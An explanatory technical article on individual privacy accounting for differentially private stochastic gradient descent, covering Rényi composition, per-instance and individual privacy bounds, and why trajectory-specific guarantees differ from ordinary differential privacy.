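# Individual privacy accounting in DP-SGD: why some training examples are better protected than the worst-case bound says

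## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and the worst-case bound

Individual privacy accounting calculates how well a training procedure protects each record in its training data. The procedure is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the most popular method for training neural networks on sensitive data, such as medical images or text messages, with a provable bound on what the result can reveal about any one record. The standard analysis gives every record the same bound because it assumes that each one influences the model as much as the algorithm allows at every training step. Many records have less influence, and individual accounting uses this to give them tighter bounds.

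Training needs such a limit because an attacker with access to a model can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the training set, and can sometimes recover the record itself. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), whose version of DP-SGD most later work follows, cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system.

### What (ε, δ)-differential privacy promises

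Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of a randomised procedure, so it makes no sense to ask whether a dataset is differentially private. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra training example, that is, one more record. These are neighbouring datasets. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

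Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) explains ε through a person who is deciding whether to withhold their record and considers some outputs of the procedure "bad". If δ is zero, taking part changes the probability of a bad output by at most a factor of e^ε. The same factor limits what an attacker can learn about whether the record was in the data. An attacker who starts at even odds can reach odds of at most e^ε to 1, or about 73% confidence when ε = 1.

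The guarantee also limits how accurately an attacker can tell from a trained model whether a given example was used. The attacker's rate of correct "used" guesses is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to test implementations. Suppose the attacker wrongly guesses "used" in 1% of the runs that left the example out. If δ is negligible, the attacker can correctly guess "used" in at most about 2.7% of the runs that included it when ε = 1, and about 55% when ε = 4. When ε = 8, the bound gives no limit at that error rate, but it still limits correct guesses to about 30% if the attacker wrongly guesses "used" in only one in ten thousand runs.

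δ is harder to interpret. People often describe it as the probability that the ε limit fails, but Mironov points out that this covers two very different kinds of failure. In one, the protection weakens by degrees and some deniability always remains. In the other, with probability δ, the attacker learns for certain whether the record was there. A procedure that exposed each record outright with probability δ would expose δN of N records on average, so the standard advice is to keep δ far below 1/N. Practice is a little laxer: the usual δ of 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images, is only half of 1/N.

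The differential privacy guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker already knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls every training example except the one being protected, which is possible when the data is crowdsourced from volunteers.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model in small steps. At each step, the program computes a gradient for each example in a random batch. The gradient is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the model's error on that example fastest. The program then moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the average gradient. The length of an example's gradient, called its norm, measures how strongly that example influences the step. DP-SGD caps each gradient's norm and adds random noise to the update.

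1. Each example enters the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate. This is Poisson sampling, and it makes the batch size vary from step to step.
2. The program computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to the clipping threshold C, multiplying g by min(1, C/‖g‖). With C = 1, a gradient of norm 10 shrinks to a tenth of its length, and one of norm 0.3 stays as it is.
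4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, multiplies by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the current parameters.

Abadi and colleagues write the noise as a multiple of C, so a setting of 4 in their paper means σ = 4C. They also acknowledge that their proof assumes Poisson sampling, while programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency.

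DP-SGD shortens gradients whose norm exceeds the clipping threshold C, but it never lengthens shorter ones. Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C near the median norm of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. With that setting, roughly half of all gradients fall below the threshold.

### From one step to a whole run

The sensitivity of a calculation is the furthest its result can move between neighbouring datasets. For the sum of clipped gradients it is C, because an extra example adds one vector of norm at most C. (If neighbours differ by swapping one record for another, the two vectors can be 2C apart. This larger value appears in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), which develops a machine-checked version of the DP-SGD analysis.) An attacker who sees the noisy sum therefore has to work out which of two bell-shaped distributions it came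 from. Both have width σ and their centres are at most C apart, so the task gets harder as σ grows relative to C.

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one gives the attacker another look. The obvious approach is to compute an ε for each step and add them up. This is valid and nearly useless: for accurate neural networks the total exceeds 10,000, whereas better methods prove values below 10 for the same algorithm. Most of those methods rest on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

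D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how much more likely the output x is under one dataset than under the other. Raising it to the order α gives extra weight to the outputs that reveal the most about whether the example was included. A procedure satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) of order α with value ρ if the divergence between its output distributions is at most ρ for every pair of neighbours, in both directions. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to a quantity of sensitivity C, Mironov derives ρ = αC²/(2σ²).

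If one step has RDP value ρ₁ and the next has ρ₂, both at order α, then releasing both outputs has value at most ρ₁ + ρ₂. To prove this, write the divergence for the pair of steps as an integral over the first output and then the second. If the second step has value at most ρ₂ *whatever the first output was*, its factor comes out of the integral and only the first step's contribution, ρ₁, remains. So the second step may depend on the first output, as a gradient depends on the current model, but ρ₂ may not. Abadi and colleagues accordingly fix the number of steps and the privacy parameters before training starts.

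At the end, Mironov's conversion turns the total ρ back into the usual form:

ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α−1).

Any order α > 1 gives a valid ε, so an accountant, the program that keeps this tally, computes ε for many orders and takes the smallest.

Sampling still has to enter the calculation. An example that is absent from a batch reveals nothing at that step, and the attacker does not know which batches it was in. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), this mixture of random sampling and repeated steps was what motivated RDP in the first place. With the example in the dataset, the noisy sum comes from the shifted bell curve with probability q and from the unshifted one with probability 1−q. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, work out the cost of one such step exactly. For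 whole-number α, and with their unit sensitivity rescaled to C, it is

ρ = 1/(α−1) · log Σₖ (α choose k) · (1−q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp((k²−k)C²/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α. They also prove a simpler bound, 2q²αC²/σ², which holds when q is at most 1/5, σ is at least 4C and α is not too large. The q² is the reason sampling helps so much: halving the sampling rate cuts this bound to a quarter.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4C, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. At order 20, the exact sum is about 0.000065 per step, or 0.65 for the run. The conversion adds log(100,000)/19, about 0.61, which gives the ε of 1.26 that they report. Looser analyses of the same run give a larger ε. The best general composition theorem before their work gave 9.34, and the simpler bound gives about 2.5. A tighter conversion formula, used in *Have it your way* (Boenisch,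 Mühl and colleagues, 2023), lowers the 1.26 to roughly 1.04.

### Where the worst case enters

Every figure in that example uses the clipping threshold C in place of the training example's actual gradient norm. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trace this to the definition of differential privacy. The inequality has to hold for all neighbouring datasets, and the composition rule requires each step's privacy loss bound to hold for all models that earlier steps might have produced. Those possibilities include an example whose gradient reaches the threshold, so the accountant assumes a gradient of norm C for every example at every step.

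Assuming that every gradient has the maximum norm C is safe because a shorter gradient never reveals more than a longer one. Mironov and colleagues prove this by rescaling. A smaller shift with a given amount of noise is equivalent to a shift of C with more noise. An attacker could produce the noisier version from the less noisy one by adding noise, which reveals nothing new about the data. The next section uses the same fact to derive a formula for each example.

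The worst-case ε depends only on q, the ratio σ/C, the number of steps and δ, so an engineer can compute it once, before training, and publish it without having looked at the data. But it is the same for every example, whether a blurred, mislabelled photograph whose gradient reaches the threshold C at every step or a typical one whose gradient has shrunk to a tenth of C after the first few passes.

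A better proof could lower the worst-case bound for everybody only slightly. For a single Gaussian step without sampling, the two bell curves at the maximum distance describe the worst case exactly, as *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) notes. For whole runs, the evidence comes from attacks. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) built a dataset that the untrained model already labelled perfectly, set the learning rate to zero and inserted a gradient of their own design. Their attack demonstrated a leakage of 3.6 against a theoretical ε of 4, so a universal guarantee much below 4 would be false for those settings. They conclude that better analysis can no longer make the same trained model "more private" unless it adds new assumptions.

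The worst-case bound leaves open whether a particular example has a smaller ε in a particular dataset or run. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) gives bounds for one fixed dataset with and without one fixed example. Yu and colleagues tie the bound to the sequence of intermediate models that a run produced. Each smaller ε comes from fixing something that ordinary differential privacy lets vary, and the guarantee holds only for what was fixed.

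### Measured privacy and assigned privacy

A separate line of research, with names very similar to individual privacy accounting, also gives different people different values of ε but chooses them beforehand. In *Conservative or Liberal?*, Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015) start from surveys in which some people care intensely about privacy and others hardly at all. A single ε strict enough for the first group adds more noise than the second group's preferences require. Their "personalized differential privacy" lets each user state a privacy level that the algorithm must meet, for instance by including the records of more cautious users with lower probability.

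Boenisch and colleagues give groups of examples different privacy budgets in DP-SGD in two ways. One gives each group its own sampling rate, so that examples with a larger budget enter more batches. The other gives each group its own clipping threshold, which changes how large the common noise is relative to that group's gradients. They tune the settings so that every group should use up its budget just as training ends. Within each group, the accounting is still worst-case. It treats an example with a budget of 2 as if its gradient reached the group's threshold at every step, however short the gradient really is.

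Individual accounting, as Yu and colleagues use the term, leaves the training updates unchanged and calculates afterwards how much each example leaked, rather than setting those values in advance. It can also be combined with assigned privacy budgets. Boenisch and colleagues report that combining such budgets with a form of individual accounting gives better accuracy than the accounting alone.

The difference also affects who may see the numbers. Jorgensen and colleagues treat the stated privacy levels as public, so they require that a level reveal nothing about the person's data. In their example, a politician wants extra protection for their browsing history because of their job, regardless of what the history contains. A measured ε cannot meet this requirement in general, because it is calculated from the training example's own gradients.

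## Theory for one training step: how a smaller gradient lowers the privacy loss

Calculating an example's individual ε starts with its privacy loss at a single training step. For a given model, the example has one gradient, and the privacy loss depends on how far that gradient shifts the noisy sum relative to the noise's standard deviation. The only property of the example that the resulting formula uses is its gradient's norm.

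### When every example is in the batch

Suppose first that the sampling rate q is 1, so every example enters the batch. Let g be the clipped gradient of one example and v the sum of the other examples' clipped gradients. The noisy sum follows a Gaussian centred on v without that example and on v + g with it, with the same width in both cases.

An attacker who knows v can subtract it. The noise is equally wide in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until g lies along the first one. The other coordinates then contain the same noise with or without the example, so the attacker only has to decide which of two bell curves of width σ the first coordinate was drawn from, one centred on 0 or one centred on ‖g‖. The number of parameters and the direction of g don't affect this choice.

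At an output x, the curve centred on ‖g‖ is higher than the curve centred on 0 by the factor

exp((2‖g‖x − ‖g‖²)/(2σ²)).

The Rényi divergence of order α raises this factor to the power α and averages it over x drawn from the curve centred on 0. For such an x, the average of exp(tx) is exp(t²σ²/2). Setting t = α‖g‖/σ² gives an average of exp((α²−α)‖g‖²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α−1 leaves

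ρ = α‖g‖²/(2σ²).

Swapping the two curves gives the same value. Feldman and Zrnic (2021), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, use this formula as their first illustration of individual RDP, their term for the RDP bound for one fixed example. The formula is the standard one for Gaussian noise, with ‖g‖ in place of the clipping threshold C.

When a gradient's norm reaches the clipping threshold, the individual privacy loss equals the worst-case value. Below the threshold, the loss is proportional to the square of the norm, so halving the norm reduces the loss to a quarter, and reducing the norm to a tenth reduces the loss to a hundredth.

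Suppose C = 1 and σ = 10, and an attacker who starts with even odds on whether an example was used sees the result of one step. The attacker can guess correctly at most 52% of the time if the example's gradient norm is 1, and 50.4% if it is 0.2. Both are close to chance, and the difference becomes important only over many steps.

### A run of 100 steps

In real training, the norms depend on models that earlier noisy steps produced, which makes it harder to justify adding up the individual values. To avoid this difficulty, the following example assumes the norms are fixed in advance. It has 100 full-batch steps, with C = 1, σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

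An example whose gradient has norm 1 throughout has an RDP value of 0.005α per step, or 0.5α for the run. Converting to (ε, δ) form gives ε = 0.5α + 11.5/(α−1). The smallest value is 5.3, near α = 5.8. The table compares that example with two others. Its last column gives the best accuracy possible for an attacker who starts at even odds, sees all 100 noisy sums and knows everything except whether the example was included.

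| Gradient norm | RDP for the run | Best order α | ε from RDP | Exact ε | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 0.5α | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 1 for 20 steps, then 0.1 | 0.104α | 11.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 59% |
| 0.2 at every step | 0.02α | 25 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 54% |

The middle row describes an example that the model learns early. The first 20 steps account for 96% of its RDP total, and the last 80 steps raise its ε only from 2.25 to 2.29.

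Between the top and bottom rows, the RDP value falls 25-fold but ε falls only about fivefold, because ε depends on the spread of the privacy loss as well as its mean. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the factor by which one curve exceeds the other, and it varies with the noise. If the RDP value for the run is Kα, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with mean K and standard deviation √(2K). Shrinking the norm to a fifth divides the mean by 25, from 0.5 to 0.02, but divides the standard deviation only by 5, from 1 to 0.2.

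Roughly speaking, ε has to be large enough that the privacy loss almost never exceeds it. With δ at one in 100,000, that point lies several standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation contributes most of ε. A result whose proof Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, checked by machine makes this exact for the RDP conversion. Rearranged, it reads

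ε = K + 2√(K · ln(1/δ)).

For δ = 10⁻⁵, this is the mean plus 4.8 standard deviations. When K is small, the square root dominates and ε is nearly proportional to the gradient norm. The relative spread among examples is therefore much smaller in ε than in RDP values.

The RDP route also overstates ε, by about 20% in the top row and 35% in the bottom one. With norms fixed in advance, 100 Gaussian steps are exactly as revealing as one step whose two bell curves lie μ standard deviations apart, where μ is the square root of the summed squared norms, divided by σ. For such a pair, *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives the exact relation

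δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. From top to bottom, the rows of the table have μ = 1, 0.46 and 0.2. A tighter conversion from RDP, which Sato also verifies, gives 4.7 for the top row and 0.79 for the bottom one, closing more than half of the gap. The exact values differ by a factor of six, so the looseness of the RDP conversion slightly understates the advantage of a small gradient.

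### When the batch is random

With a random batch, the noisy sum comes from the shifted bell curve only with probability q, the chance that the example is in the batch. The worst-case analysis assumes a shift of size C, whereas Yu and colleagues use the example's own gradient g as the shift. For a given σ and q, the divergence between the outputs with and without the example again depends only on the norm of g.

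That description holds the rest of the batch still, whereas in practice the other examples also enter at random. Each true output distribution is a mixture over all the batches that the others could form. *Gradients Look Alike* handles this by adapting the worst-case proof of Mironov and colleagues. The Rényi divergence between two such mixtures is at most the largest divergence between matching components, so it is enough to bound one batch at a time. Every batch gives the same bound, because adding the example moves the sum by g regardless of which others are present. The result for whole-number α is

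ρ = 1/(α−1) · log Σₖ (α choose k) · (1−q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp((k²−k)‖g‖²/(2σ²)),

with k running from 0 to α. This is the worst-case sum with the actual norm in place of C. It covers both directions of the comparison, since Mironov and colleagues proved that the direction the sum describes is the more revealing one.

At order 2 the sum has only three terms. For k = 0 and k = 1 the exponential equals 1, so those terms are (1−q)² and 2q(1−q), which add up to 1−q². The third term is q² · exp(‖g‖²/σ²). The whole expression becomes

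ρ = ln(1 + q²(exp(‖g‖²/σ²) − 1)).

With q = 0.01 and σ = C = 1, a gradient of norm 1 has ρ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and one of norm 0.2 has ρ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The ratio is 42, whereas the full-batch formula would give 25. It is higher because the exponential grows faster than the squared norm inside it. With more noise, the exponential is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the ratio approaches 25. At σ = 4C, it is about 26.

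When the noise is this low, higher orders widen the difference further. The last term of the sum is q^α · exp((α²−α)‖g‖²/(2σ²)). Its second factor grows exponentially in α², which eventually outweighs the exponential decay of q^α. The product passes 1 once α exceeds 1 + 2σ² · ln(1/q)/‖g‖², and the RDP value then becomes very large. This threshold is about order 10 for norm 1 and about order 231 for norm 0.2. At order 16, the RDP value of a single step is 3.1 for norm 1 and 0.000033 for norm 0.2.

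This affects the final ε because the conversion adds ln(1/δ)/(α−1), which is small only at high orders. An example with gradients at the threshold is limited to low orders, where the conversion adds more. Over 1,000 steps with these settings, norms fixed in advance and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order for norm 1 is 8 and ε is about 2.5. For norm 0.2, the best order is about 75 and ε is about 0.31. Reducing the norm fivefold therefore lowers ε about eightfold here, compared with about fivefold in the full-batch run.

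### What each definition holds fixed

The formulas take an example's gradient norm as given, but the privacy definitions they rely on differ in what else is fixed. Ordinary differential privacy fixes neither the example nor the dataset, so its guarantee must hold for every possible example and dataset.

Ebadi, Sands and Schneider (2015), in *Differential Privacy: Now It's Getting Personal*, replace the single ε with a function that assigns a value to each possible record. The value for a record must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in that record. They call this personalised differential privacy, though Jorgensen and colleagues use nearly the same name for privacy levels that users choose. In one example, a query about the drinking habits of adults has ε = 0 for Adrian, who is 13, because his record cannot affect the answer whatever else the database contains. Individual RDP applies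 the same idea but uses the Rényi divergence as its measure. Feldman and Zrnic fix an example and take the largest divergence over all datasets that contain it, up to a given size.

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) also fixes the dataset. Wang argues that it makes sense to calculate the risk for the dataset the curator actually holds, because differential privacy already assumes an attacker who knows everything except whether the target is in the data. An algorithm with a worst-case ε of 10 might have an ε of 0.1 for a particular example in a particular dataset.

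| Definition | Example | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential privacy | any | any |
| Personalised privacy (Ebadi and colleagues) | fixed | any that contains the example |
| Individual RDP (Feldman and Zrnic) | fixed | any that contains the example, up to a size limit |
| Per-instance privacy (Wang) | fixed | fixed |

For many calculations, fixing the dataset greatly changes the privacy bound. Wang studies linear regression, where a record's effect on the fitted line depends on how unusual the record is among the others and how badly a line fitted without it would predict it. A record that is ordinary in one dataset could dominate the fit in another. A bound that must hold for all datasets can therefore be infinite for every record, even though the per-instance effect is finite as long as the data determine a unique fit.

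At a given model, however, adding the example changes the sum of gradients by exactly g, regardless of how many other examples there are or what they contain. The largest effect over all datasets is therefore ‖g‖, the same as the effect on any one dataset. Both definitions lead to the same formula at a single step, even though one gives a much stronger guarantee. They would not agree in this way for an average over the actual batch, because adding the example would change that average by different amounts in different batches.

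With random batches, a small difference remains between the exact individual and per-instance RDP values. Individual RDP has to cover the dataset that contains only the example. In that dataset, v is always zero and the formula describes the two distributions exactly, so no smaller value can hold for all datasets. For one fixed larger dataset, the random presence of the other examples might hide the target a little more, so the true per-instance value can be lower. The proof in *Gradients Look Alike* does not account for this effect because it bounds each batch separately.

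### Why an individual value is not yet a guarantee

Feldman and Zrnic warn that a bound on individual RDP does not by itself give anyone a formal privacy guarantee, because the bound's value depends on the record's sensitive content.

Suppose a hospital trains a model as in the 100-step example. A patient's record has gradient norm 0.2 if their scan is normal and norm 1 if it shows a rare disease. Before agreeing to take part, the patient asks how well the training will protect them. The hospital can answer "0.98" only by assuming that the scan is normal, which is the fact the patient wants to keep private. An answer that holds in either case has to be 5.3. If the hospital wants to promise everybody the same number without looking at any records, that number must cover every possible record, which makes it the ordinary worst-case bound. Ebadi and colleagues and Wang both show formally that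 taking the largest value over everything their definitions hold fixed gives standard differential privacy.

The patient's ε also reveals information about the data. If the hospital told an outsider that this patient's ε was 0.98, the outsider would learn that the scan was normal without seeing the model. An example in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) shows that the privacy loss at one particular released output can reveal even more. Someone who knows that their own record is not in the dataset can combine that output with their own privacy loss to calculate the exact quantity that the noise was hiding.

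The same dependence rules out lowering the noise to match the largest gradient in the dataset, and Wang advises against it. If no gradient norm exceeds 0.2, a programmer could cut σ from 10 to 2 and the ratio of norm to noise would be no worse than the earlier worst case. But the noise level would then depend on the data, which makes this a different algorithm with different per-instance values. Adding one example with norm 1 would push σ back up to 10, and anyone who could see the width of the noise could tell that such an example had been added.

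An individual value is still a valid description for one fixed dataset and one fixed example. It limits every attack that tries to tell the two output distributions apart, and *Gradients Look Alike* uses per-instance bounds in this way to explain why attacks on many examples fail. To obtain a formal guarantee, Feldman and Zrnic set a single budget in advance and require every example's accumulated value to stay within it. The individual values then determine how long the algorithm may use each example, but the guarantee is the budget, which is the same for everyone in the dataset.

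## Theory for a whole training run: why individual losses cannot simply be added up

The 100-step example fixed every gradient norm in advance, but in real training nobody knows all the norms until the run is over. A training example's gradient at step t depends on the current model, which contains the noise from every earlier step. In two runs on the same data, the same photograph might have a gradient norm of 0.1 at step 50 of one run and 0.8 at step 50 of the other. Its privacy loss at that step is therefore random, but the usual composition rule adds up only values fixed before training.

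### Where the composition proof breaks

Consider just two steps. Let x be the model after the first step, and let P(x) and Q(x) be its probability densities with and without the example. Let ρ₂(x) be the example's RDP value at the second step if the first step produced x. The Rényi divergence for the two steps together is at most

1/(α−1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1) · exp((α−1)ρ₂(x))], with x drawn from P.

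Drawing x from P instead of Q lowers the exponent on the ratio from α to α−1. If ρ₂ is the same for every x, its exponential factors out of the average, as in the ordinary composition proof, but if ρ₂ varies with x, the two factors must be averaged together. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) gives extra weight to the models that reveal most about the example. If those models also tend to give the example a large gradient at the next step, large values of the two factors occur together, and the total privacy loss can exceed the sum of the averages.

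The usual fix is to replace ρ₂(x) with its largest value over all possible models. Feldman and Zrnic warn that this probably cancels the benefit of individual accounting, because an individual value depends much more on the model than a worst-case value does. In DP-SGD the Gaussian noise can move the parameters anywhere, so the maximum includes models that no real run would reach. Some simple models avoid this problem. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by a prediction error between −1 and 1, so a short feature vector guarantees a small gradient at every possible model. A neural network usually offers no such guarantee, because some setting of its weights will push the example's gradient up to the clipping threshold, which makes the individual bound equal to the worst-case bound.

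Fixing the dataset does not help either, because the noise still varies. Yu and colleagues say this is why earlier work on per-instance privacy, such as *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, focused on convex training problems. Wang briefly extends per-instance privacy to several steps but, as Feldman and Zrnic point out, assumes that the value at each step is fixed.

### Fixing the observed trajectory

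Yu and colleagues avoid the maximum by fixing the models that one run actually produced. This sequence of intermediate models is the run's trajectory, and their definition treats the whole trajectory as the output of training. Choose an example d and a set A of possible outputs. A training procedure M satisfies output-specific (ε, δ)-differential privacy for d at A if, for every dataset D, with D′ the same dataset plus d, and for every set S *inside A*,

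Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which A contains every output and ε is large enough for every possible example.

For a run that has reached step t, Yu and colleagues let A contain every trajectory that begins with the observed models θ₁, …, θₜ₋₁. The model at step t may be anything. The observed models determine the example's gradient at each step, and therefore its norm. Their theorem adds up the RDP values for those norms and converts the total in the usual way:

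ε = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₜ + log(1/δ)/(α−1).

This requires the example's exact norm at every step, including the steps at which the example was not in the batch.

The proof compares real training with an imaginary procedure. In real training, each step starts from the model the previous step produced. In the imaginary procedure, step 2 always starts from the observed θ₁, step 3 from the observed θ₂, and so on, whatever the preceding step produced. Because these starting points are fixed, the norms are constants and ordinary composition applies. Both procedures have the same chance of producing the observed trajectory, since in each it is the product of the chances of producing θ₁, then θ₂ from θ₁, then θ₃ from θ₂, and so on. Yu and colleagues conclude that the imaginary procedure's bound also holds for real training, as long as S stays inside A.

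Like the one-step formula, the bound applies to any dataset D. The other examples affect only which trajectory occurs.

### What a guarantee for one trajectory promises

Taken literally, the theorem guarantees nothing after the first training step. Gaussian noise is continuous, so the probability of producing exactly the models θ₁, …, θₜ₋₁ is zero, with or without the example. Every set S inside A therefore also has probability zero, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 + δ, which holds for any ε, including 0. Yu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows directly from their definition. Their proof multiplies the probabilities of exact models, which are all zero under Gaussian noise.

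Replacing the exact trajectory with a narrow band around it changes little. If a model has a single parameter and each noisy sum must fall within 0.1σ of its observed value, each step stays in the band with probability at most 8%. The probability of staying in it for five steps is then at most about 3 in a million. That is below the usual δ of 10⁻⁵, so the inequality again holds for any ε. The probability is far smaller for a real network, which has millions of parameters and trains for thousands of steps.

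A guarantee for a subset of outputs can be informative when the subset is likely enough. *Privacy accounting εconomics* (2022) considers a mechanism that flips a coin, answers a query with noise if it lands heads, and returns a blank if it lands tails. The blank reveals nothing about the data, so an analyst who receives one can use the same privacy budget for another query. This works because the blank has a substantial probability, which an exact DP-SGD trajectory does not have.

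Yu and colleagues analyze the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the observed trajectory with the example in the training data divided by its density without it. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether the example was included and sees every intermediate model ends up with odds equal to this ratio. In 2017, Ligett and colleagues defined ex-post privacy, which bounds the ratio at a single outcome. Yu and colleagues chose not to use it because it does not convert cleanly to the (ε, δ) form that Gaussian noise requires.

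For the imaginary procedure, their calculation shows that the logarithm of the ratio exceeds ε with probability at most δ. A short argument gives a similar result for real training. Choose the order α before the run. Let L be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the end of the run, and let R be the sum of the example's RDP values along the way. Both are random. Over all runs that include the example, the average of

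exp((α−1)(L − R))

is at most 1, because at each step the definition of RDP limits the expected growth from L to what R subtracts. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can exceed 1/δ in at most a fraction δ of runs. In all other runs,

L ≤ R + log(1/δ)/(α−1),

and the right-hand side is the ε that Yu and colleagues calculate for that run. The same argument works in the other direction, for runs without the example. Feldman and Zrnic use a closely related average in their own proof.

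The calculated ε therefore has a meaning in real training. If a hospital trained many times, the evidence about a patient in each trajectory would stay within that trajectory's own ε in all but a fraction δ of runs. Choosing the best order after training, as is normally done, weakens this result slightly. Someone who tries 60 orders can restore it by using δ/60 in the formula, which increases the logarithmic term by about a third when δ = 10⁻⁵.

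A more awkward limitation is that δ bounds the failure rate across all runs together. Suppose only one run in 1,000 gives the patient an ε as low as 0.5. All the failures could fall among those runs, and their failure rate could be as high as 1%.

### The dispute over random models

*Gradients Look Alike* objects that the guarantee of Yu and colleagues would require the intermediate models not to be random. This is a valid objection to calling the result differential privacy, because a value calculated from one trajectory describes only that trajectory.

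Yu and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that the model a company releases comes from one particular training run, and the people in its training data may care more about that model than about others the company could have trained. If a patient's risk depends on whether that run happened to give their scan large gradients, an average over hypothetical runs omits information the patient would want.

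This defence is strongest when the attacker sees the whole trajectory. Most companies release only the final model, and many different trajectories could have led to it. The likelihood ratio for the final model is an average over all of them, including some in which the example had much larger gradients than in the observed run. A small ε for the observed trajectory therefore does not guarantee a small likelihood ratio for the released model. Yu and colleagues note, in a different context, that their guarantee holds after further processing only if the processing is one-to-one, and discarding the intermediate models is not. Under ordinary differential privacy, however, hiding part of the output can never weaken the guarantee.

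### Averaging the cost over possible runs

*Gradients Look Alike* keeps the intermediate models random. Its per-instance bound limits the Rényi divergence between the distributions of all runs with and without the example. The difficulty is the entangled pair of factors in the two-step formula. Hölder's inequality separates them, however strongly they are correlated. For any p > 1 and non-negative X and Y,

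E[XY] ≤ (E[X^p])^(1/p) · (E[Y^(p/(p−1))])^((p−1)/p).

The proof works backwards from the last step. Let X be the exponential of the last step's cost and Y the factor that measures how much the earlier models reveal. Raising Y to the power p/(p−1) turns the earlier steps' divergence of order α into a divergence of a slightly higher order,

α′ = αp/(p−1) − 1/(p−1).

(The printed theorem has 1/p as the last term, but the proof has the correct 1/(p−1).) The divergence of a run with n steps is therefore at most the divergence of its first n−1 steps at order α′, plus

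1/(p(α−1)) · log E[exp(p(α−1)ρₙ)],

where ρₙ is the example's random cost at step n and the average is over the models that training might have produced by then.

The same argument then removes step n−1, this time starting from order α′, and continues back to the first step. The final bound can be written as

ρ(run) ≤ Σₜ 1/(p(αₜ−1)) · log E[exp(p(αₜ−1) · ρₜ)],

with t running from 1 to n. Here ρₜ is the cost of step t at order αₜ, and

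αₜ = 1 + (α−1) · (p/(p−1))^(n−t).

If the example's privacy loss at some step is the same in every run, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the step contributes that loss, as in ordinary composition. If the loss varies between runs, the step contributes more than the average loss but no more than the maximum.

### Choosing p

A small p weights the runs more evenly but makes the order grow quickly. With p = 2, α−1 doubles at each step back in time, so a run of 100 steps would multiply it by 2⁹⁹. A large p keeps the order almost constant but pushes the average towards the maximum, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

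*Gradients Look Alike* sets p = 3n, where n is the number of steps. Each step back then multiplies α−1 by 1 + 1/(3n−1), and n−1 steps multiply it by less than e^(1/3), or about 1.4. The order at the first step is therefore below 2α.

*Gradients Look Alike* acknowledges that early steps can still add more privacy loss than under the standard analysis, because the theorem evaluates them at a higher order. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the RDP value is proportional to the order, so the increase is at most about 40%. With random batches and little noise, it can be far larger. In the earlier setting of q = 0.01, σ = C = 1 and 1,000 steps, suppose an example's gradient has norm 1 at every step of every run. Ordinary composition then gives the smallest ε, about 2.5, at order 8. Under the theorem, if the last step uses order 8, the first uses order 10.8, and a step's RDP value is already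 more than 40 times as large at order 10 as at order 8. Lowering the final order to about 6 avoids this jump, but the conversion to ε then adds more, and the result is about 3.0. The standard bound of 2.5 remains valid, so an accountant can always report the smaller of the two.

### How much rare runs matter

With p = 3n, the average gives enormous weight to runs in which the example's privacy loss is high. In the earlier 100-step run, the example's norm falls from 1 to 0.1 after 20 steps. Suppose that in a few runs the norm instead stays at 1 until the end, and that the share of these runs is the same with and without the example.

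| Share of hard runs | ε from the theorem with p = 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| One in a million | 4.9 |
| 1% | 5.5 |

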